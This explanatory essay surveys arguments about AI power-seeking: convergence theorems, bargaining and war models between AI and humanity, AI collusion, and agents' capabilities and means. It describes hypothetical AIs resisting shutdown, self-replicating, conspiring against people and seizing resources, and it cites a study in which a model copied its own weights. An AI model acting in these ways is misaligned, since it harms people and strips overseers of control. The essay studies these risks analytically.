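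In their proof, whenever one version of the robot prefers the cupboard to everything else, swapping the cupboard's value with a room's produces a version that goes right. Versions that prefer the cupboard therefore can't be in the majority. For agents that maximise average reward, Turner and colleagues prove that versions preferring permanent shutdown are never in the majority if the agent could instead stay in some other state for good, whichever values are shuffled.

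They apply the result to Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, moving left ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

### Where trained systems may differ

The theorem describes agents that follow optimal policies in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. Trained systems rarely behave optimally. Turner and colleagues compare the problem to a lottery. You could choose the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win, because you don't know which ticket it is. Similarly, if two of the three rooms have keypads that the robot will never work out, it really has only one room to choose from, and the chance that it goes right falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

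To deal with this, they also define power relative to the policies an agent knows how to find. In one example, there are five possible final states and rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it can reliably reach three of the states, and to 5/6 once it can reliably reach all five. By this measure, an agent can become more powerful by learning, even if its environment doesn't change.

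In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli went further and considered a range of decision-making methods, including optimal, random and learned ones. Their argument relies on being able to redirect the same system towards different outcomes by changing its target. Turner has since come to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI alignment.

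The agent must also be far-sighted. Suppose the hall has a random reward of its own and the robot cares only about its next step (γ = 0). The robot then compares two random rewards, so it is as likely to choose the cupboard as the hall. This fits the earlier point that a short time horizon makes an agent less ambitious.

Even for a far-sighted agent, the more powerful position is not always better for most goals. Suppose position A is worth 10 for one goal and 4 for each of two others, while position B is worth 1 for the first goal and 5 for each of the others. If power is measured by average value across goals, A is more powerful, with 6 against about 3.7, but B is better for two of the three goals. Turner and colleagues prove that their model contains such cases, in which seeking power is not the best course for most reward functions.

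The assumption of symmetry matters most for real systems. "Most goals" here means most ways of shuffling values among outcomes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers instead usually try to choose good values, but add that this may be hard. They also caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

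### Choosing later, or leaving it to chance

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an advanced agent's desires are random, and finds that much less follows than Omohundro and Bostrom claimed. He asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia is likely to choose if each possible outcome satisfies her desires to a random degree.

If Sia makes a single decision between two options with different expected results, she is equally likely to choose either. The cleaning robot example shows why this doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues. Suppose that going right drops the robot into one of the three rooms at random. It must now compare the cupboard with the average of the three rooms. The cupboard's value is a single random number, which is as likely to be above that average as below it, so the robot goes right half the time.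 The three rooms made going right more likely only because the robot could choose among them later.

Gallow does find three tendencies in agents with random desires.

- They favour options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can have one known outcome or enter either of two lotteries, each with 1,000 different possible outcomes. Both lotteries will almost certainly look mediocre to her, because good and bad outcomes average out. The known outcome will look better than both about half the time, so she chooses it about half the time and each lottery about a quarter of the time.
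- They favour keeping their present desires, as Bostrom expected.
- They favour options that give them more choices later.

He finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources. These can give an agent more choices, as survival does at the fork, but they don't always. A robot that avoids the cupboard but is then locked in a bare cell forever has survived without gaining any choices.

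Even the claim that agents tend to preserve their goals is disputed. The philosophy paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to.

Like Carlsmith, Gallow stresses that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, making itself more intelligent first would only delay the delivery. Some definitions make power valuable automatically, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your goals without giving anything up. Gallow replies that free birthday candles are valuable in the same sense, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them.

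A common answer is that a superintelligence could gain resources so easily that it would have no reason not to. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small has already assumed something about its desires. He is right about some drawbacks, since being clever doesn't make lying less unpleasant for an agent that hates deception. But others shrink as ability grows. An agent that needs an hour to earn what would take a person a year gives up less of whatever else it wanted to do, almost regardless of what that was.

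### How much we can predict without knowing the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state what is right about the convergence argument without relying on rewards at each step or on a particular environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's earlier model does rely on a particular environment, one in which agents divide resources among regions of the world.

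Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree of choices, chance events and final outcomes. Each strategy gives it a "lottery", meaning a probability for each outcome. Its power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, and it chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility.

To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney imagines that its utility function is random and makes only three assumptions:

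- no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent values, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how probable a utility function is;
- no range of utility functions is impossible;
- the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

He then defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, one more powerful than the other. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every probability distribution over goals that meets his three assumptions.

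The result depends on which of four measures of power he uses.

| Measure | Position A gives more power than position B when | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A would meet the inclusion test if outcomes in B swapped labels | Weak |
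| Permuted interiority | A would meet the interiority test if outcomes in B swapped labels | Strict |

A key to one extra room gives a robot more power by inclusion, but the robot may not care about having the key if its goal doesn't involve that room. Extra money might increase its power by interiority, if the money made every possible project more likely to succeed. Any agent that cared about anything would then want the money and accept at least a small risk to get it.

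Permuted inclusion is weaker because an extra option may appeal only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway. In one of Tarsney's examples, the first position makes outcome 1 more likely than outcome 2. The second makes outcome 2 more likely and gives the agent an extra option that raises the probability of outcome 2 further. Agents that prefer outcome 2 like this option, but they would have chosen the second position without it. An agent is therefore still equally likely to choose either position, even though the second offers more options.

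Tarsney's account supports some of the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, because it can't affect anything. If it survives, it could usually get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Free information never reduces an agent's options, since the agent can ignore it. The case for money or computing power is weaker, because few resources help with every possible goal. Most real choices also close off some options while opening others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply exactly.

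### Why some positions cannot be ranked

Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, there is no scale of power we could use to predict, for every pair of positions, which one an unknown agent would probably prefer.

In the four-outcome case of his proof, the agent in position A can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3. In position B, it can favour one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the others have 1/6 each.

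An easy-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other three a utility of 1. In A it can rule out the bad outcome, so its expected utility is 1. In B the bad outcome has a probability of at least 1/6, so its expected utility is at most 5/6, and it prefers A. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. It can expect a utility of 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B, so it prefers B.

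Both kinds of agent are possible under Tarsney's assumptions. Nearly all agents will choose A if nearly all are easy to please, and B if nearly all are hard to please. A scale that ranked either position higher would therefore give the wrong prediction for one of these populations. To predict better, we need to know something about where the agents' goals come from.

The difficulty shrinks if an agent can get close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be better placed than this, whether it is easy or hard to please, and one that can bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as well placed. Predictions from convergence are therefore more reliable for the agents that worry Bostrom, which have a good chance of overwhelming superiority, than where many agents of similar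 strength compete and even the most powerful can't control everything.

But an agent may find absolute power attractive without trying to get it. Tarsney acknowledges that, like Carlsmith's employee, it may hold back if its present prospects are good or trying has serious downsides.

One person can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. They would lose it only if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way.

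Tarsney also considers agents that dislike the act of seeking power, an aversion Carlsmith would call an inhibition. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking for its own sake as averse to it. The two possibilities then cancel out, and the agent may still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. This seems reasonable for an agent chosen at random, but developers train their systems not to lie, steal or resist correction. If the training works even moderately well, aversion will be more common than attraction.

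### From a useful thing to a catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe runs together three claims, each stronger than the last:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would increase a wide range of agents' chances of achieving their goals;
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things;
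- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

He illustrates the gap between the first two with a bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The gap between the second and third is even larger. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly any try to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

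Thorstad is right that the first claim doesn't imply the others. His example assumes that he would escape punishment, so only his values hold him back. But it can't show that artificial agents will have such values. To argue that they will, he relies on the moral understanding of language models. Russell had imagined a system that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with only this aim, and asked whether it would consider doing the same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

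This is evidence that such a model would understand why the plan is wrong. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task, with a deadline and no one asking about ethics. As with the robot that fetches coffee, understanding what people want is different from having it as a goal.

Thorstad also denies that ordinary misalignment is enough for a catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but there is no reason to expect it to take over the world. The argument works only if agents care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so much that it outweighs this loss. He accepts that training sometimes goes wrong, as when an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train in more varied environments,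 and thinks that no known example is nearly severe enough to support the argument.

The best reply to his third claim is that he asks for evidence that a wide range of agents would probably go this far, when Carlsmith's argument requires only that some misaligned systems do. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. If only one agent in a thousand would go to such lengths, the danger would depend on how many agents people build and whether the other 999 could stop it.

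### A cupboard with a thousand shelves

One of Thorstad's objections is to how Turner and colleagues count outcomes. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. In every one of those states, the agent could be doing something harmless, such as counting sheep.

The cleaning robot's designers could do something similar by putting 1,000 shelves in the cupboard and letting the robot choose one to rest on for good. If each shelf gets its own random value, there is a 99.7% chance that the best place is in the cupboard. The reasoning that led us to expect the robot to avoid the cupboard now implies that it will go in. Either designers have a simple way to make agents safe, or a sensible robot would value all the shelves about equally. If it would, then we also learned little about the original cupboard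 by counting outcomes.

The objection succeeds against predictions that rest on counting alone, but not against arguments that start from a particular goal. A robot whose goal is clean rooms gives every shelf a value of 0, so it goes right however many shelves there are. The coffee robot's reason for avoiding shutdown also comes from its particular goal, since it can't deliver coffee from Dreamland.

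He also objects that avoiding shutdown is the wrong conclusion to prove. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that agents would try. It still matters without that motive. The company agent that buys the region's only supplier isn't trying to disempower anyone, but if it also prevents its owners from switching it off, they have lost the easiest way to limit the harm.

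Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about real agents by shuffling their goals. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two outcomes would turn him into a robber, but this doesn't mean that he could easily have become one. He didn't acquire his values at random during his upbringing, and neither would a superintelligent system trained on reasonably good data.

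This is a strong objection to treating the fraction of shuffles as a probability, but goals that people choose can favour power more than random ones do. If the values are random, the cupboard is the best place a quarter of the time. The owner of a cleaning business would hardly ever give the cupboard the highest value, because she bought the robot to clean rooms. Her robot would therefore go right more than three-quarters of the time, unless she also trained it to go into the cupboard when she asked.

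## Rivals: when an ambitious agent would fight, bargain or leave others alone

An agent can seek power without conflicting with anyone. For example, a robot that avoids a cupboard so it can keep cleaning rooms takes nothing from other people. The RIVALRY premise is that ambitious agents will also have reason to weaken others.

The company agent from the first section might want to remove a rival because the rival holds resources, such as a warehouse or a contract. It might also fear a regulator who owns nothing it wants but could close it down. Or it might expect somebody, perhaps its own owners, to build another agent with different instructions, and that agent could become a more dangerous opponent than any person.

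The agent's best response depends on the rival it faces. If someone owns a warehouse it wants, it can buy the warehouse and then has no further reason to harm the seller. It can satisfy a regulator by obeying the law. A possible new competitor is harder to deal with peacefully, because even people with little money and no weapons could build a competing agent if they had enough computer chips. To prevent this, the agent would only need to control the chips. People might survive that, but they would lose control of a technology they depend on.

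### Would it simply ignore us?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, examined the hope that a powerful agent with no interest in people would leave them alone. Frank Tipler, for example, had argued that such an agent would not need our resources because resources are so abundant.

The model divides the universe into separate regions. The agent decides what to do in each one, limited by the resources it holds, and some actions bring in more resources. It scores the final state of every region and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects the score.

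A region offers a "cheap lunch" if the agent can gain resources there without any lasting loss, as when solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if these gains would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the benefit elsewhere is greater than the most the agent could lose there.

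They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, destroying it for one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares only about a warehouse, which contains 0000, and not about a village, which contains 0101, the arrangement the villagers prefer. If the agent leaves the village alone, it has to burn two of the warehouse's digits to change the other two, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns the whole village, it has enough energy to change all four of the warehouse's digits into 1s.

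Now suppose the agent values 1s equally in both places. It keeps the village's two 1s but burns or changes both 0s, so the villagers still lose the pattern they wanted. An agent that cares about a place can therefore ruin it for the people who live there if it wants something different from what they want.

Tipler's point about abundance doesn't show that an ambitious agent would leave Earth alone. An agent with solar panels throughout the asteroid belt could still gain by covering Earth with them too, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Tipler would need to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources.

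If people fight back, a war for their resources might use up more than it wins, and the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't apply to a war like that. The agent in their model cares only about outcomes, so it can't object to killing or stealing in themselves. It also always finds the best possible plan, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can't use the model to predict when a less capable agent would start to behave like the one they describe. They also accept that an agent would trade with people whenever trade was the easiest way to get what it wanted from them, and they think it's reasonable to expect this until the machine is much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

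### Why fight if both sides lose by it?

War destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why two rational states would fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the destruction.

Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100. If they fight, the AI has a 60% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 in the war. The AI can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and humanity can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. These add up to 80, because the war uses up 20. Any split of the 100 that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than fighting.

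More generally, if the AI's chance of winning is p, a deal has to give it a share between

100p − (the AI's cost of war) and 100p + (humanity's cost of war)

The more damage a war would do, the more room there is for a deal, but each side's share depends largely on its chance of winning. Suppose the AI's chance of winning, p, rises to 0.99 and war damage would reduce its payoff by only 1. The AI can now expect 98 from fighting, so humanity can't bargain for more than 2. The two sides may still avoid war, but on terms that could be disastrous for people.

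Fearon assumes that the two sides don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. He doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since rivals can add money to a deal or draw lots. Mafia families apparently avoided fights by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. But Jesse Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. If the loser can start a war anyway, the lottery hasn't settled the dispute.

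### How bargaining can fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have as little reason to negotiate with us as we have with ants. He argues that information failures, power shifts and missing focal points would make war between AIs and people more likely than the simple model suggests.

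An information failure occurs when the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of resources, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the AI puts its own chance at 80% and humanity puts its own at 50%, the AI won't accept less than 70 and humanity won't accept less than 40, so no division satisfies both. With these losses, no deal is possible if the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

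Goldstein expects disagreements like this because nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between AIs and people. Many people may also assume that machines will always be docile. Talking might not resolve the disagreement. An AI could prove its strength by showing engineers how it would break into the power grid, but they would then fix the weakness. If it only claimed to have a way in, they might suspect a bluff because, as Fearon notes, each side has an incentive to exaggerate.

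A power shift can cause war even when both sides have perfect information. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90%. It could then expect 80 from war, so it would accept no deal that left humanity more than 20. Humanity can expect 30 from fighting now. The AI might promise to leave humanity 35 permanently, which both sides would currently prefer to war. But once the AI was stronger, it would gain by breaking that promise, and no authority could stop it.

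In this example, humanity is the side with a reason to attack. An AI that foresaw this might strike first, even if it was content with the current division. War could therefore begin without either side wanting to conquer the other.

The AI could try to prevent war by giving humanity more before the shift in power. Suppose there are two pots of 100, one now and one after the shift, and a war now would decide who gets both. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to humanity. If humanity can count on 20 from the later pot, the AI can prevent war by giving it slightly more than 50 today. But if there are three later pots, fighting now is worth 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150. Humanity could get no more than 40 from the later pots, so even giving it all of today's 100 wouldn't be enough. This fits Powell's (2006) finding that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to fail.

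Goldstein expects shifts in power as AIs gain data and computing power, sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and help to improve one another. Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that lets people install an off switch will be weaker in every later negotiation, and so will people who let the AI improve itself. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement would still shift power slightly.

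Focal points matter mostly after a war has started. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can limit a war without discussing it if there is an obvious place to stop, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore has reason to hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

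Human armies can base that confidence on precedent and on having similar things to lose. AIs might have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return for the safety of ours, and their computers might be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would at least be a border to respect. He also recommends better measurement of what AIs can do and limits on how fast their abilities grow. The limits would address the power shift directly, but only if governments could enforce them on every developer.

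### Small contracts instead of a peace treaty

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein are more pessimistic about what would happen by default. In their game, an AI and humanity each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, so it includes people shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humanity attacks | Humanity ignores the AI |
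|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humanity 0 |
| The AI ignores humanity | AI 0, humanity 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humanity attacks, the AI's payoff is 1,000 if it also attacks and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity ignores the AI, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce the treaty against the winner.

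Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. Courts could enforce a bargain of this size, and both sides would gain. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each will have gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

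The calculation assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but no number of trades is enough if the discount is too large. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, the total can't exceed 3 ÷ 0.0006 = 5,000. Fear of betrayal has a similar effect. With a 0.1% chance before every trade that the other side will attack, trading is worth only about 3,000.

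Larger or faster-growing trades would improve these figures, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to become enormous. Trade makes a stable peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because, as they acknowledge, a side that expects an attack does best to attack even if the gains are that large.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, nobody in these cases expected their trading partners to become many times more powerful within a few years.

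The proposed rights could help cause such a change. An AI that can own property can buy computing power, which might raise its chance of winning a war from 60% to 90%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withdraw the rights from AIs that used their wealth to become more dangerous, and would not grant rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction. These conditions should help while courts can enforce them, but they offer less protection against an AI that has become too strong for the courts or has hidden its purchases.

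### What the weaker side has to offer

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, is more optimistic. He argues that agents with different values will usually gain more from trade and compromise than from fighting. He thinks rational parties go to war because they are unsure of each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises or can't divide what they want, and he sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and advanced AI. He still estimates that if AI transforms the world this century, there is about a 5% chance that a misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction.

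Barnett is right that different goals aren't enough to start a war. Companies compete for the same customers and settle most disputes without violence. His argument is weakest on promises, because an AI that keeps improving may have less and less reason to honor its earlier ones.

He might add that people could remain useful to machines that were better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant, who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists call this comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live and the AI could use its own chips for something more valuable.

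An AI short of energy would need something that people need too. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might do better to take the energy and let people starve. Comparative advantage explains why trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but an AI might also be able to replace them. Suppose trade with a town is worth 5 to an AI, while the town's land and electricity would be worth 8. Seizing the town would be better for the AI than trading if it lost less than 3 in the process.

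People can protect themselves by having something to offer an ambitious AI or by making sure it would lose a lot if it attacked. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources the AI values if it took over. The system would have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it, and people would risk setting it off by mistake. If the AI could take what it wanted while losing almost nothing, neither trade nor threats would give it much reason to hold back.

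Barnett has suggested that even a very small share might leave people well off. In the earlier example with p = 0.99, humanity kept at most 2 out of 100. If the economy later grew a hundredfold, 2% of it would be worth 200, twice the size of today's whole economy. But people would need food before that growth happened. At the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would occupy roughly 4% of the world's land, and farming now takes up about a third of it. An AI trying to expand quickly might want that land and energy most in the early years, when people would be least able to give them up.

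### Rivalry and alliances between AIs

An ambitious AI may also face rival AIs. If their goals differ, each has a reason to stop any other from taking everything, and people might benefit from the stand-off. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith says the classic arguments pay relatively little attention to this situation, which he considers an important weakness.

AIs might be better than states at avoiding war with one another. Clifton suggests that they could exchange copies of themselves so that each could check the other's commitments. They could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their agreement.

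These methods may not be available early on. An AI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect could fall behind its rivals, and AIs might learn to wage a destructive war before they learned to read one another's designs. The ability to make binding commitments can also cause a war. If one AI commits to accepting no less than 60 out of 100, and another has already committed to no less than 50, their demands can't both be met and neither can back down. Clifton adds that training might produce spite. When developers keep only the agent that does best relative to its opponents, an agent can gain by giving up 5 points to make an opponent lose 10.

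A war between AIs could kill many people even if neither side was hostile to them. A settlement might be no better for people. If two AIs built a successor to serve both their goals, it would have no reason to serve human interests too, unless one of the AIs cared about people or needed their cooperation.

AIs could also band together against people. Goldstein describes how they might begin with strikes at the companies that use them, then pool resources for research and eventually set up police forces to protect themselves. They wouldn't need a government to start a war, since loosely organised groups of people have fought many civil wars without one.

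A conspiracy becomes harder to keep secret as it grows. If each AI has an independent 10% chance of reporting the plot, a group of five has a 59% chance of keeping it secret, and a group of twenty has a 12% chance. Each member's share also shrinks. Suppose the group has a 60% chance of taking resources worth 100 and would divide them equally. Each member can expect 12 in a group of five but 3 in a group of twenty, so an AI that already earns 5 from honest work might join the smaller group and refuse the larger one.

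Goldstein recommends a wide range of AI designs, partly because systems that think differently would find it harder to work together. Copies of one model would not have the same difficulty. If one copy is willing to join a plot, the others probably are too, and if they all want the same result, they don't need to bargain over how to divide the gains.

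## Means, and the point at which control is lost

Even AIs that agree completely on a plan need some way to carry it out. An agent's means are everything it can use to do so:

- capability, or what it can do when it tries, such as write software, plan or persuade;
- access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, and permissions, meaning the actions it has authority to take;
- money;
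- computing power;
- copies of itself, which can work in many places at once;
- running time, or how long it can work before someone stops it or its task ends;
- human helpers, who may be employees, dupes or sympathisers.

An agent can sometimes use one of these to make up for the lack of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, notes that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. An agent with money might pay a person to pass them on its behalf.

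A shortage of one resource can also make the others useless. The OpenLife agents had internet access and twelve weeks of running time, but they could not earn the $15 a day they needed to keep going. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of coding agents at $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. An escaped agent that wanted to work on that scale would need 160 times as much money per day as the OpenLife agents did.

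Much of the risk also depends on where people deploy an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers how critical the surrounding systems are, as well as the agent's access and permissions. An agent that manages cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

### Why ambition and means multiply each other

An agent can have a lot of ambition and few means, or the reverse.

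| | Few means | Extensive means |
|---|---|---|
| Little ambition | An agent renames holiday photos on one laptop | A system balances a national electricity grid from minute to minute |
| High ambition | An agent told to grow a company as much as possible can only write suggestions | The same agent has a bank account, rented computers and permission to sign contracts |

The grid system could black out a country through a fault, but it would not resist the engineers who came to repair it. The agent that writes suggestions might have a reason to resist its owners, but it could do so only by persuading people. If it also had a bank account and computers, it could move money or start copies of itself before its owners intervened.

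Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of trying to seize power and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance that it seizes power is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If its means grow until an attempt would succeed half the time, that chance rises to 5%. If it also becomes ambitious enough to have a 50% chance of trying, the chance that it seizes power rises to 25%.

The increase can be even steeper, because an agent's chance of success affects whether it tries. With the values used earlier, Carlsmith's employee steals only if she puts her chance of success above about 58%. If her estimate rises from 50% to 60%, she makes the attempt, and if that estimate is right, the chance of a successful theft jumps from 0 to 60%.

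An ambitious agent with few means might behave perfectly for years. If its owners take this as proof of good character and give it access to their bank account, they remove one of the limits that kept it well behaved. Ambition also tends to increase an agent's means, since an agent with a use for more computers has a reason to look for them.

### How capable agents are now

The best-known measure of agents' capability is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, in human working hours, that an agent completes half the time. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours, though the model itself might need much less time for such a task. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or nearly sevenfold growth each year.

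The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon were 10 hours, the true one could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

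The hours also don't measure difficulty evenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

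In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

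Results from ordinary work are mixed too. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and found that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

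OpenAI's agents can launch training runs for new AI models. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, list AI research alongside military systems and critical infrastructure as examples of high-stakes settings. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, agents' daily running time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, and that by mid-October more than a tenth of researchers were running at least 16 agents at once. Outside the laboratories, people have given agents wallets, email accounts and permission to trade. Several agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, as the next section describes.

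Evidence about self-replication is older. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on the skills an agent would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their performance as high on tasks that involved obtaining computing power and more varied on the rest. In a separate laboratory study, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and it copied them to a new server. Today's models are far more capable, so the failures in these tests offer little reassurance.

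### What the figures leave out

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component skills, but not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. Such a loss would require an agent to combine many skills over a long period.

Suppose gaining power took four jobs in a row, each as hard for an agent as OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that succeeds at 35% of such jobs would complete all four only 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴). If it assigned four copies to each job and needed only one of them to succeed, its chance would rise to 82% on each job and 46% on all four. But this assumes that the copies fail independently and that failure has no consequences. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a single failed break-in could alert the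 victim.

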